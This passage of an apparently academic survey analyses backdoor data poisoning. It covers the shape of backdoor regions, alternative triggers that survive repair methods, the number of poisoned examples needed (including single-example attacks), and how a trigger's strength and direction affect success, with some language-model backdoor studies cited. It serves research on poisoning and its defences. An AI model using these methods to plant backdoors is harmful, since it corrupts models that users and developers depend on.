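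The proof relies on strong assumptions. The final layer is linear, features and gradients have bounded size, and few clean inputs lie close to a boundary. The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction around the clean solution. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and deep networks generally violate it. Finally, the proof assumes that each poisoned example shifts the boundary independently of the others and, on average, in the direction the attacker wants, which is already much of the conclusion.

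The guarantee is also weaker than "exponentially fast" suggests. The proof bounds the probability of failure by $e^{-ck}$, where *c* depends on the average push from one poisoned example relative to the largest possible push. Since an average can't exceed the maximum, *c* is at most 1/8. With ten poisoned examples, the proof therefore guarantees at most a 71 percent probability of success. Each example's push also shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, so for a fixed *k*, the band the result covers narrows as the training set grows.

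Feng and colleagues measured a stronger effect than this in controlled poisoning experiments. With five to ten relabelled examples, the probability that all points in the band received the target label rose above 95 percent. They also found that a relabelled example from the band shifted the network's parameters about ten times as much as one from the interior of a class. They give these results in their introduction without describing the experiments in detail, so it is hard to know how far the findings generalise.

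### An isolated pocket or a broad extension

A backdoor could be a small region of the target label surrounded by correctly labelled inputs, which the sign-change functions allow. It could also be a broad extension of the region that already belongs to the target class, which is the only possibility for half-spaces. A large network can represent either, so which one it learns depends on training.

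In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) describe a perfect backdoor. A patch trigger sets certain pixels to fixed values, and all inputs with those values at those pixels form a flat slice of the input space. Wang and colleagues prove that if every triggered input gets the target label, and no other pattern has this effect, the backdoor region is exactly this slice. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but the slice is a useful standard of comparison.

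A real network can't match it exactly, because the slice has no thickness and a network's scores change continuously with its input. Inputs close enough to a triggered one get almost the same scores, and therefore the same label.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small five-layer network trained on five clusters of points in a plane. The trigger sets a point's second coordinate to 0.6, and the network learned to give the target label to a band around the line where that coordinate is 0.6. With a larger poison fraction, the attack success rate rose and the band followed the line more closely.

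In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested how stable a classifier's predictions are around triggered images. They added random noise to an image 250 times and calculated the entropy of the predicted labels. The entropy is 0 if the label never changes and highest if all labels come up equally often. If triggered images sat in small pockets within the region of their original class, noise would often move them out of the pocket and change the label, so the entropy would be high.

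A network was trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with 15 percent of the training data poisoned. Adding noise to an image rarely changed the network's label if the image contained the trigger, but often changed it if the image was clean. A similar pattern that the network had not seen in training did not have this stabilising effect.

Labels were also more stable where the backdoor worked better. After excluding backdoors that did no better than chance, Grosse and colleagues found a correlation between average entropy and attack success rate of −0.58 across 79 pairs of backdoor and target class on Fashion-MNIST. The correlation was −0.77 across 17 cases on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

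Grosse and colleagues then used a statistical test on the entropies to distinguish images with a working trigger from clean images and images with unused patterns. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST. The Fashion-MNIST networks had only about 250 poisoned examples among more than 50,000, so the effect does not depend on heavy poisoning. The CIFAR-10 result is less convincing because they deliberately undertrained those networks to about 60 percent clean accuracy. When a network's predictions on clean images are uncertain, they change easily, which exaggerates the contrast with triggered images.

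*Model X-ray* (2024) provides similar evidence from plots of decision regions. The labels in plots of backdoored models had significantly lower entropy than those in plots of clean models, as expected if a single class took up more of the space.

Such stable regions also occur in networks that were never poisoned. Grosse and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to both clean and backdoored networks. This method searches a trained network for a small pattern that sends every image to one chosen class. The patterns it found worked on every image they tried, and the test flagged all of them as backdoors, including those from clean networks. Results were inconclusive for universal adversarial perturbations, which cause errors on many images but not necessarily the same error. Any pattern that reliably overrides the rest of the image may produce this stability.

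Random noise also can't show whether a boundary is close in one particular direction. A search for the smallest change to an image that changes its label is a stricter test. According to *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), earlier work found that this search takes substantially more steps for a triggered image than for a clean one. Triggered images therefore seem to lie well inside the target region by this measure too.

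The region is narrow in some respects. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, estimated how often a trigger works over all possible images that contain it, most of which don't look like anything recognisable. The result differed significantly from the attack success rate on test images. Grosse and colleagues summarise this as showing that the trigger works only when combined with images from the training distribution. Learning theory would suggest the same, because the poisoned examples are ordinary inputs with the trigger added, and they don't show the classifier how to label meaningless images that contain it.

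A language model can learn a fairly narrow trigger too. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor in a small set of weights added to an existing model. The trigger was a reference to a numbered section of a particular internet standard. The researchers tested 42 phrases, including references to other standards and versions of the trigger with different capitals, spacing or punctuation. The results led them to reject their hypothesis that any technical authority followed by a section number would set off the backdoor, in favour of a narrower one.

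### Alternative triggers

If the backdoor region is larger than the set of inputs with the original trigger, other changes might move an input into it. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) call such changes alternative triggers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They trained two types of image network on three datasets, using four kinds of trigger and poisoning 5 or 10 percent of the training images.

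For each network, they averaged the features of clean images, then averaged the features of the same images with the trigger, and called the direction from the first average to the second the backdoor direction. They then took 100 CIFAR-10 images and a network whose trigger was a white square, and moved the features of each image along this direction without adding the square. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7 percent at the start to about 90 percent at 0.6 of the distance that the real trigger moves the features. It was nearly 100 percent at the full distance and stayed there up to 1.5 times that distance. If the triggered features lay in a small pocket, the probability should have dropped as the features moved past it.

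Abad and colleagues then searched for alternative triggers. For each image, they looked for small pixel changes that would both raise the score of the target label and push the features in the backdoor direction. No pixel could change by more than 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness range. With 10 percent poisoning, between 63 and 100 percent of the altered images received the target label, depending on the dataset, network and original trigger.

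They also applied two published repair methods to backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. The success rate of the original triggers fell to between 8 and 21 percent, but alternative triggers still succeeded on 63 to 87 percent of images. This suggests that a network can stop responding to the original trigger while remaining vulnerable to others that produce the same target label.

It is less clear that these routes belong to the backdoor. Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region as all features that the network assigns to the target class, so any image that gets the target label is in the region by definition. They did not run the same targeted search on clean networks, which also have adversarial examples for almost any class.

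One of their results suggests that ordinary weaknesses play a part. In one CIFAR-10 network, a trigger that slightly warps the image succeeded only 60 percent of the time, while the alternative triggers succeeded every time. The alternative triggers are also less convenient for an attacker than the originals, because each works on only one image and the attacker needs access to the model to find it. By contrast, anyone can wear the purple sunglasses that Chen and colleagues used as a trigger.

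In a standard network such as ResNet-18, one of the two types that Abad and colleagues used, the final layer calculates a linear score for each class and picks the highest. The features that give a class the highest score always form a convex region, which means that the straight line between any two points in the region also lies inside it. Triggered images and genuine members of the target class therefore share one connected region of feature space, so the triggered images cannot form an isolated pocket there. They could still form one in input space, because the earlier layers can map many separate areas of input space onto the same region of features. For example, triggered pictures of cats could form an isolated pocket among ordinary pictures of cats.

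Researchers disagree about how close the target region comes to ordinary inputs. One test is to alter an image until the network mislabels it, without aiming for any particular new label, and record which label it gets. According to *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the new labels are evenly spread in a clean network, but in a backdoored one more than 40 percent are the target label. This held for each of ten possible target labels. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) adds that the features of these altered images resemble those of triggered images. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, disturbed the network's neurons instead of the images. Most of the errors in backdoored networks went to the target class, even though no image had the trigger.

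Abad and colleagues ran the same kind of untargeted search on their own backdoored networks and got the opposite result. The target label was among the least common outcomes, at about 1 percent for the warping trigger on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the backdoor region is not near most inputs. The cause of the disagreement is unclear, but it may have mattered that they started from pretrained networks and trained them for at most 20 epochs, or passes through the data.

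For three of the four kinds of trigger, the target region was still close to almost every image, but the regions of other classes were closer. A search aimed directly at the target label reached it for 97 to 99 percent of CIFAR-10 images while changing each pixel by at most 8/255. For the fourth kind, in which a second network generates a separate trigger for each image, the same search reached the target label only 22 percent of the time.

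## How many poisoned examples are needed

Even when the hypothesis class contains a backdoored classifier, the attacker has to supply enough poisoned examples for training to select it. In Manoj and Blum's theory, the number of poisoned examples matters, not their fraction of the training set.

### Why the theory counts examples

Suppose the attacker wants triggered inputs to escape the target label at most a fraction ε of the time, and will accept a probability δ that the attack fails. In Manoj and Blum's Theorems 3 and 9, a sufficient poison count is of order

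$$m = \frac{\text{VC}(H) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The amount of clean data does not appear, because extra clean examples don't contradict the poisoned ones and so can't outvote them.

A linear classifier on 784-pixel images has a VC dimension of 785. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives (785 + 3)/0.01, or about 79,000 poisoned images, with constant factors dropped. That is 7.9 percent of a training set of a million images but 0.008 percent of a billion. This estimate is rough, because the general bound for ERM also multiplies the VC dimension by log(1/ε), which would raise the estimate to about 360,000.

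In the line example, suppose the triggered negative points are spread evenly over the segment with *z* between −2 and −1. Any half-plane that separates the clean classes and fits the poisoned examples must assign the attacker's label to every point on the segment to the right of the leftmost poisoned example. So the attack success rate is at least 99 percent if any poisoned example falls in the leftmost 1 percent of the segment. The probability that none of the *m* poisoned examples does is 0.99^*m*, which drops below 5 percent at exactly *m* = 299, compared with the 600 given by the formula.

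The percentage of poisoned examples matters again when the backdoor conflicts with clean data. In the rectangle example, an attacker who used *x*₂ = 20 as the trigger needed one poisoned example for every 80 clean ones, so the number of poisoned examples had to grow in proportion to the clean data.

The same is true of attacks on ordinary inputs. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who replaces a fraction η of the training set to make the learner misclassify one chosen test input. They prove that, on the hardest data distributions, even the best learner has an error rate of order *d*η, where *d* is the VC dimension. With *d* = 10 and η = 0.1 percent, this is about 1 percent. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, show that if no classifier in the class is perfect,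 the unavoidable extra error is of order √(*d*η), or about 10 percent in this example, ignoring logarithmic factors. In both settings, a fixed number of poisoned examples does less damage as the dataset grows, because clean data give the learner information about the input under attack, which they can't do for a trigger that never occurs in them.

Real attacks need far fewer examples than the VC formula suggests. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reproduces the attack by Gu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and reports that 75 poisoned images, or 0.15 percent of the training set, were very effective.

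If the network's VC dimension were a million, which is low for a modern image network, the formula would give about 100 million poisoned examples, or 2,000 times the size of the training set. The formula covers every classifier that fits the data, including very strange ones, whereas ordinary training probably favours simple rules such as "this mark means this label". In experiments on language models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025; *SilentCall*, 2026).

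### A trigger in a random direction

The random-direction attack on linear classifiers in Manoj and Blum's Theorem 5 requires a number of poisoned examples of the same form. The attacker still needs some ordinary inputs to add the trigger to, but does not need to know which *s* of the *d* dimensions the data occupy, as long as *d* is at least of order *s* log(*s*/δ)/γ², where γ is the margin.

The attacker draws a random vector of length 1 and adds it to each input. In many dimensions, such a vector has only a small component in any given direction. The condition on *d* keeps its component along each of the *s* data directions below γ/√*s*, so by Pythagoras's theorem the part of the vector inside the data's subspace is shorter than γ. Adding the vector therefore can't move an ordinary input across the true boundary, so its true label stays the same. The rest of the vector lies outside the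 subspace, and the classifier can put weight on that part without changing how it classifies ordinary inputs.

Again ignoring constants, the condition requires about 12,000 dimensions when *s* = 20, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. This is stricter than necessary, because only the component perpendicular to the boundary can change a true label. Even in 784 dimensions, that component is typically about 0.04, well below the margin.

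### When one example is enough

A single poisoned example is enough for some learners. Hoang (2024) proves this in *The poison of dimensionality* for linear and logistic regression when the attacker knows all the clean data. Each training example pushes the weights in a direction given by its gradient, and training stops where the gradients sum to zero. The attacker picks any model, adds up the clean examples' gradients at that model, and constructs one example whose gradient cancels the sum. The chosen model then minimises the training loss.

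Peinemann and colleagues prove that an attacker can manage without seeing individual training examples. For linear classification, the attacker must know:

- the model type and learning algorithm, including the constant *C* that weights errors against the penalty on large weights
- the number of training examples, *n*
- a radius *R* that contains all the inputs
- a bound *B* on the size of the classifier's scores.

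The attacker picks a random direction, places one point $x_p$ at a distance *r* from the origin along it, and labels it +1. At test time, the trigger adds *B* times $x_p$ to an input. Let τ be an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between $x_p$ and any clean training input, ignoring its sign. In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most inputs, so τ can be small. The backdoor is certain to work if this limit holds and

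$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right).$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the trained classifier *f* gives $x_p$ a score below 1, and move its weights slightly towards $x_p$. The loss on the poisoned example falls at a rate of $Cr^2$. The losses on the clean examples rise at a combined rate of at most $Cn\tau Rr$, and the penalty on large weights rises at a rate below 1. If $Cr^2$ is greater than $1 + Cn\tau Rr$, the move reduces the total loss, which contradicts *f* being the minimum. Under this condition, *f* must therefore give $x_p$ a score of at least 1, and solving the inequality for *r* gives the bound. Adding *B* times $x_p$ to an input then raises its score by at least *B*, so even a score of −*B* rises to at least zero, which the classifier counts as +1.

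With *n* = 1,000, τ = 0.1, *R* = 1 and *C* = 1, the poisoned point must be just over 100 times as far from the origin as the farthest clean input. About 1,650 dimensions are enough for a random direction to meet the limit on τ with 95 percent probability. If clean scores range from −3 to 3, the trigger moves each test input by 300 times the data radius. With a million training examples and the same τ, the poisoned point must be 100,000 data radii from the origin.

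This is a worst case, where every clean example pulls against the poisoned one as hard as τ allows. In practice, many clean examples already score beyond the margin and exert no pull, and the pulls of others partly cancel.

Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven datasets, including word counts from e-mails, features of phishing websites, voice measurements from patients with Parkinson's disease, handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. In the classification tasks, one poisoned example made the model give the attacker's label to every test input containing the trigger, with at most a modest drop in clean accuracy. For the e-mail, Parkinson's and CIFAR-10 data, the poisoned point lay within the data radius. The theorem's margin of safety is therefore very large. With roughly 2,000 e-mails and 57 features, its formula requires about 1,000 times the radius for a 95 percent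 guarantee.

On CIFAR-10, the trigger was about four times as long as the data radius, so the resulting images fall outside the valid range. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave open whether anyone would notice the attack. A simple length check would catch a point 100 radii away. A point within the radius would pass, but a person might well spot it because an image made from a random direction looks like static.

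The theorem also extends to ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The networks have no bias terms, so multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by ten. If the attacker adds a large enough multiple of $x_p$ to an input, the result is nearly a scaled-up copy of $x_p$ and gets the same label as $x_p$. The proof requires very wide layers and assumes that training moves the weights only a limited distance from their random starting values. This assumption is demanding here because a poisoned example with a very large norm produces large weight updates.

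Both versions assume that the training set contains the poisoned example. If the learner instead draws *n* examples at random from a pool in which a fraction *k*/*n* is poisoned, the probability of drawing at least one poisoned example is about 1 − e^(−*k*), or 95 percent for *k* = 3.

### Bounds that weaken as the poison fraction falls

Other guarantees do depend on the poison fraction. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, consider an attacker who adds the trigger to a share α of the target class's training examples and leaves their labels alone. They bound the rate at which triggered test inputs escape the target label by a quantity of order

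$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \times \text{average training loss},$$

plus several smaller terms. The fraction enters because the average could hide a large loss on a few examples. Ignoring constants, an average loss of 0.001 means that the poisoned examples have an average loss of at most 0.01 if they make up 10 percent of the data. If they make up only 0.1 percent, their average loss could be 1, and the bound is useless.

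This does not contradict Manoj and Blum, whose learner fits the training set perfectly, because this part of the bound approaches zero as the training loss does. But another term divides a measure of the network's complexity by α. If that measure shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, as is typical for *N* training examples, the bound still requires a poison count that grows faster than √*N*. The count can grow much more slowly than the dataset, but it cannot stay constant. The risk bounds in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) also scale with the inverse of the poison fraction, so they include a factor of *N* when there is a single poisoned example.

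Clean-label poisoning also needs extra conditions on the trigger, because the training set contains no triggered inputs from other classes. If the target class is "aeroplane", no training image shows a dog with the trigger. Yu and colleagues require a trigger that would mislead a network trained on clean data, looks similar on different images, and makes poisoned examples easy for the network to separate from clean ones.

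They tested such a trigger on CIFAR-10, changing no pixel by more than 16/255.

| Share of all training images poisoned | Poisoned images | Share of target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 300 | 6% | 86% |
| 1% | 500 | 10% | 93% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 20% | 94% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 91 and 93 percent. The dataset was the same size each time, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, and the results can't show which mattered.

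### Trading count for strength

An attacker with few poisoned examples can often compensate with a stronger trigger. The tradeoff is easy to calculate from the proof by Peinemann and colleagues. With *k* copies of the poisoned point instead of one, their pull on the weights becomes $kCr^2$. In the *n* = 1,000 case, the required trigger length falls from 100 radii for one copy to about 10 for ten copies and about 1 for a hundred.

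A hundred copies are about 9 percent of that training set. If the attacker can't place points beyond the data radius, this guarantee requires the poisoned examples to be a fixed share of the data, roughly τ, because the combined influence of the clean examples grows with their number.

There is no such pull in a direction where clean data have no component, and the guarantee requires only that *r* exceed 1/√(*kC*). With four times as many copies, the poisoned point can be half as long. The same square-root rule holds in Seddik and Seddik's result for lazy training, where a sixteenth of the poison requires four times the strength.

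More copies also allow a weaker trigger at test time. In the line example with *C* = 1, if the attacker adds *k* copies of the point (0, *r*), labelled +1, the learner gives $x_2$ a weight equal to the smaller of *kr* and 1/*r*. This weight is largest when *r* = 1/√*k*. Clean scores are at most 2 in absolute value, so the trigger works once the weight times $x_2$ exceeds 2.

| Copies | Best training value of x₂ | Weight on x₂ | Test value of x₂ must exceed |
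|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 |

Once the training trigger exceeds its best value, making it stronger leaves a smaller weight, because the learner needs less weight to fit the poisoned example. This is why the single point at $x_2 = 4$ in the earlier example needed a test value above 8. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* gives the same explanation for why a stronger training trigger may reduce a poisoned example's influence.

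A few strong poisoned examples can replace many weak ones only if the learner lets one example have a very large influence. A learner can prevent this by capping the length of each example's gradient before averaging. Hoang shows that the attacker then needs many poisoned examples, though fewer in high dimensions. With *H* honest examples and *D* parameters, about 13*H*/√*D* poisoned examples are enough to make any model the attacker chooses a stopping point for training. That is 1 percent of *H* for 1.7 million parameters and 0.1 percent for 169 million. The theorem assumes that honest inputs point equally in all directions, and its conditions require about 150 billion honest examples for the smaller model. It shows that training would stay at the attacker's model after reaching it, but not that training would reach it.

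*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of size *N*, where *n* is the number of clean examples the most data-efficient learner needs to do the task accurately. Beyond that limit, a random sample of *n* examples would be expected to contain at least one poisoned example. For a task that takes 1,000 examples to learn, the limit would be about 1,000 poisoned examples in a training set of a million, and about 10,000 in a set of ten million.

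## The direction and strength of the trigger

An attacker can make up for poisoning fewer training examples by using a stronger trigger. How strong the trigger must be for a classifier to learn it depends on how much ordinary inputs vary in the trigger's direction. Moving an input by 3 units makes it stand out if ordinary inputs vary by half a unit in that direction, but not if they vary by 10.

### Overlap between triggered and ordinary inputs

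Wang and colleagues study constant triggers, meaning the attacker adds the same vector η to every poisoned input. The attacker poisons each training example with probability φ, whatever its class, and gives it the target label. The learner estimates the probability of each label, and its risk is the average error of these estimates. The attack succeeds if, as the amount of training data grows, the poisoned model's risk on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks as fast as an unpoisoned model's risk on clean inputs. Unlike Manoj and Blum's Problem 2, this definition allows noisy labels and a few errors.

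For squared error, the upper bounds are

$$\text{clean risk} \le \frac{R + Kq}{1-\varphi}, \qquad \text{triggered risk} \le \frac{R + Kq}{\varphi},$$

where *K* is a constant. *R* is the model's risk on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, which goes to zero for many standard methods as the training set grows. The overlap term *q* is the probability that an ordinary input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger.

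A well-trained model fits the mixture of ordinary and triggered inputs, so it gives the correct answer where only ordinary inputs occur and the attacker's label where only triggered inputs occur. It has to trade off the two labels only where both kinds of input occur. More data reduces *R* but does not change this overlap.

The lower bounds confirm that overlap is a real obstacle. Let *g* be the lowest density of the non-target class near the point one trigger length from that class's average. When *R* is negligible, the clean risk is at least of order (φ*g*)² and the triggered risk is at least of order ((1 − φ)*g*)².

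Raising the poison fraction lowers the triggered risk and raises the clean risk. At φ = 5 percent, the upper bound on triggered risk is 19 times the bound on clean risk. Wang and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using a barely visible square in the corner as the trigger. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, 41 percent of triggered images got the attacker's label. That rose to 92 percent with 1 percent poisoned and 98 percent with 5 percent poisoned. Clean accuracy was still 98 percent when half the data were poisoned, and fell to 42 percent only when 99 percent were.

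### Directions in which the data barely vary

For a trigger of fixed length, both bounds are lowest in the direction where the density of clean data falls fastest. If each class is Gaussian with the same covariance, this is the direction with the smallest variance.

Suppose the trigger has length 3 and is perpendicular to the difference between two well-separated classes, and the poison fraction is 5 percent. The best possible classifier places its boundary where triggered inputs become more common than clean ones. Its performance then depends on the standard deviation of the data along the trigger.

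| Standard deviation along the trigger | Attack success rate | Clean non-target inputs mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 70% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 0.02% |

In the first row, the two groups overlap so much that the poison has little effect on the classifier. In the last row, they barely overlap, so the backdoor works almost perfectly and reduces clean accuracy very little.

The relevant measure of a trigger's strength is the ratio of its length to the spread of the data. Seddik and Seddik also use this ratio, and Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the same criterion to natural images in *Checkerboard*.

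The direction also matters because a trigger that points from the target class towards the other class moves some poisoned examples among clean inputs with the opposite label. The upper bounds exclude such triggers unless they are very long. In a simulation with two classes 6 units apart, Wang and colleagues tried triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles. The error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger was perpendicular to the difference between the classes. That was also the low-variance direction, so the simulation can't separate the effect of the angle from the effect of the variance.

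For Gaussian data, the trigger's length must grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where *n* is the number of training examples. If the clean risk falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, the proof guarantees that the attack succeeds when the trigger is about $4\sqrt{\ln n}$ standard deviations long, which is 12 for 10,000 examples and 15 for a million. The attack fails if the trigger is shorter than some smaller multiple of $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

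"Fails" has a technical meaning here. With a large enough training set, the trigger of 6 standard deviations in the last row of the table would count as a failure, even though its 99.4 percent success rate would satisfy an attacker. This is because the clean risk of an unpoisoned model keeps falling as the training set grows, while the overlap stays the same.

If the data do not vary in some direction, clean and triggered data do not overlap, and a trigger of any length along it succeeds. This agrees with Manoj and Blum's result for data in a subspace. Wang and colleagues extend it to generative models. In their translation experiment, inserting a trigger word produced the attacker's output more than 96 percent of the time, and a standard measure of translation quality fell by only 0.3 percent.

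Their experiments on trigger strength are harder to interpret. They set a small corner square to a fixed brightness, on a scale of 0 to 255, and poisoned 5 percent of the data. As the brightness rose from 1 to 30, the attack success rate rose from 72 to 99 percent on handwritten digits and from 51 to 99 percent on CIFAR-10. The corner of a digit image is normally dark, so in theory even a brightness of 1 should be enough. But the theoretical result concerns how fast the risk falls with more data, and a real network trained for a limited time may not learn such a faint signal. On CIFAR-10, the square replaces the original pixels, so a brighter square doesn't always change the image more. In a bright photograph, a square of brightness 1 makes a larger change than one of brightness 30.

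Several of the same researchers had earlier proposed a more general account, the adaptability hypothesis, in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023). They start from kernel methods, which predict a label mainly from nearby training examples. The hypothesis is that, in an effective attack, adding the poisoned data hardly changes predictions on the original data, provided the two are far apart. With a Gaussian kernel, a training example 3 kernel widths away gets about 1 percent of the weight of one at the same point, and an example 5 widths away gets less than 0.001 percent. They report experiments on image networks that support the hypothesis, but it does not predict how well a particular attack will work, as the later risk bounds were meant to do.

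### Why a stronger training trigger can backfire

These bounds assume that the attacker uses the same trigger in training and at test time, and under them a stronger trigger is always better for the attacker. In practice, the strength of the test trigger may be limited, for example by the size of a sticker on a stop sign, while the attacker can choose any strength for training. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* fixes the test strength and varies the training strength α.

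Its model has two equally common classes with averages μ and −μ and the same Gaussian spread. The attacker adds α*v*, where *v* is a unit vector, to negative examples that make up a fraction φ of the training set, and relabels them +1. The learner fits a linear score θ·*x* with a weight penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖². The number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, to match the many real datasets that have thousands of features and only a few times as many examples.

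The attack depends on the trigger alignment *h* = *v*·θ, which is how much the score rises per unit of trigger. The clean alignment *m* = μ·θ measures how strongly the classifier responds to the real difference between the classes.

The calculation is simplest for squared loss and unlimited data. Assume that μ and *v* are perpendicular and that the data vary independently along them, with variance $s_\mu^2$ along μ and $s^2$ along *v*. Training settles where the forces on the trigger weight balance:

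$$(\lambda + s^2)\,h = \varphi\alpha\,(1 + m - \alpha h).$$

The left side is the pull towards zero from the penalty and from ordinary variation in the data, and the right side is the pull from the poisoned examples. Their average score is α*h* − *m* and their label is 1, so the bracket is how far their average score falls short of the label. A longer trigger gives each poisoned example more leverage but, as in the line example, needs a smaller weight to close the shortfall. When α is very large, *h* is about (1 + *m*)/α, so doubling the training strength roughly halves the weight.

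A similar equation determines *m*. Eliminating *m* gives

$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2},$$

where, with $k = \lambda + s_\mu^2$,

$$A = \varphi\,(k + 2(1-\varphi)\lVert\mu\rVert^2), \quad B = (k + \lVert\mu\rVert^2)(\lambda + s^2), \quad C = \varphi\,(k + (1-\varphi)\lVert\mu\rVert^2).$$

The slope of this curve is $A(B - C\alpha^2)/(B + C\alpha^2)^2$. The alignment therefore rises until α² = *B*/*C* and falls after that.

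One of the paper's synthetic examples has ‖μ‖ = 1, $s_\mu^2$ = 2, λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.2. If the variance along the trigger is 0.2, then *A* = 0.82, *B* = 2.45 and *C* = 0.66, and *h* peaks at 0.32 when α = √3.71, or about 1.93. The table compares this trigger direction with one of variance 1.8. The test trigger has strength 2 in every case.

| Training strength α | Alignment, variance 0.2 | Attack success rate | Alignment, variance 1.8 | Attack success rate |
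|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 88% | 0.09 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 91% | 0.15 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 79% | 0.18 | 64% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 56% | 0.13 | 53% |

The classes overlap heavily in this example, so about a quarter of negative inputs get the label +1 even without a trigger. At a training strength of 8, the backdoor has lost much of its effect.

With limited data, the formula keeps the same form, but its constants include a correction factor that does not depend on α. For 300 features and 5,000 examples, this factor is about 0.96, and the peak moves only from 1.93 to 1.95.

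The best training strength also depends on the poison fraction φ. In the low-variance example, reducing φ from 20 to 5 percent raises the best strength from 1.9 to 3.8 and lowers the alignment at that strength from 0.32 to 0.17. The best strength roughly doubles when the poison fraction is cut to a quarter, as in the square-root rule for lazy training. Once the training trigger is strong enough, adding poison can reduce the alignment, although the effect in this example is small.

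The peak also occurs with logistic loss. Squared loss penalises scores above 1 as well as below, whereas logistic loss keeps falling as the score rises, but by less and less. The paper proves that, under logistic loss, the alignment falls at least as fast as (log α)/α as α grows. With unlimited data, the whole classifier approaches the one that the clean examples alone would produce. This happens because a strong training trigger needs only a small weight. If the training trigger has strength 100, a weight of 0.1 adds 10 to the score of every poisoned example, which makes their loss negligible. The same weight adds only 0.05 to the score of an input with a test trigger of strength 0.5.

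This doesn't contradict the finding of Wang and colleagues that longer triggers work better. If the test trigger is as strong as the training trigger, it adds α*h* to the score, and this keeps rising. In the low-variance example it goes from 0.26 at α = 1 to 1.17 at α = 8. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, had already found this pattern in a simpler model where the data have no real classes and both triggers have the same strength. Without a penalty on the weights, the average score of a triggered input is

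$$\frac{2\alpha^2\varphi}{1 + \alpha^2\varphi}.$$

With 5 percent poison, this is about 0.1 at α = 1 and 1.7 at α = 10, and it never declines as α increases. So strengthening the training trigger hurts an attacker only if the test trigger can't be made equally strong.

### Why clean accuracy can rise

A stronger training trigger can also make the classifier better at its ordinary task. At α = 0, the poisoned examples are mislabelled negative examples that weaken the classifier's response to the real difference between the classes. As α grows, the classifier can fit them using the trigger, so they interfere less with the clean data. In the low-variance example, the clean alignment rises from 0.17 at α = 0 to 0.24 at α = 8.

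With unlimited data, a weaker response would not by itself reduce accuracy, because halving every weight leaves the sign of every score unchanged. A finite sample adds random errors to the weights, and those errors matter less when the response is stronger. For logistic regression on CIFAR-10 with about a third as many features as examples, these errors account for about 20 percent of the variance in the scores, according to the theory. Analyses that assume far more examples than features miss this effect.

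The explanation leaves out the variation that the trigger weight adds to the scores of clean inputs. This variation is tiny in the CIFAR-10 calculation, but in other cases it can make clean accuracy fall as the training trigger gets stronger. In the synthetic example with 300 features and 5,000 examples, the full formulas predict that clean accuracy falls from 72.5 percent at α = 0 to 71.8 percent at α = 1, then rises to 74.3 percent at α = 8.

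### The worst direction for the defender

In the balance equation, the variance along the trigger appears only in the sum λ + *s*², so ordinary variation acts like an extra penalty on the trigger weight. If clean inputs vary a lot in the trigger's direction, a large weight adds noise to their scores, and fitting the clean data shrinks the weight towards zero. Only the explicit penalty limits the weight if clean inputs hardly vary in that direction.

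The result extends to directions that mix high and low variance. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. For a trigger that is nearly unrelated to the class difference, the alignment depends on the direction *v* only through

$$\sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{\lambda + s_i^2},$$

where $v_i$ is the component of *v* along the *i*th eigenvector and $s_i^2$ is the variance there. Finite samples again add a correction factor. Since the squared components sum to 1, this is a weighted average, and it is highest when all the weight falls on the eigenvector with the smallest variance. That direction gives the highest alignment at every training strength.

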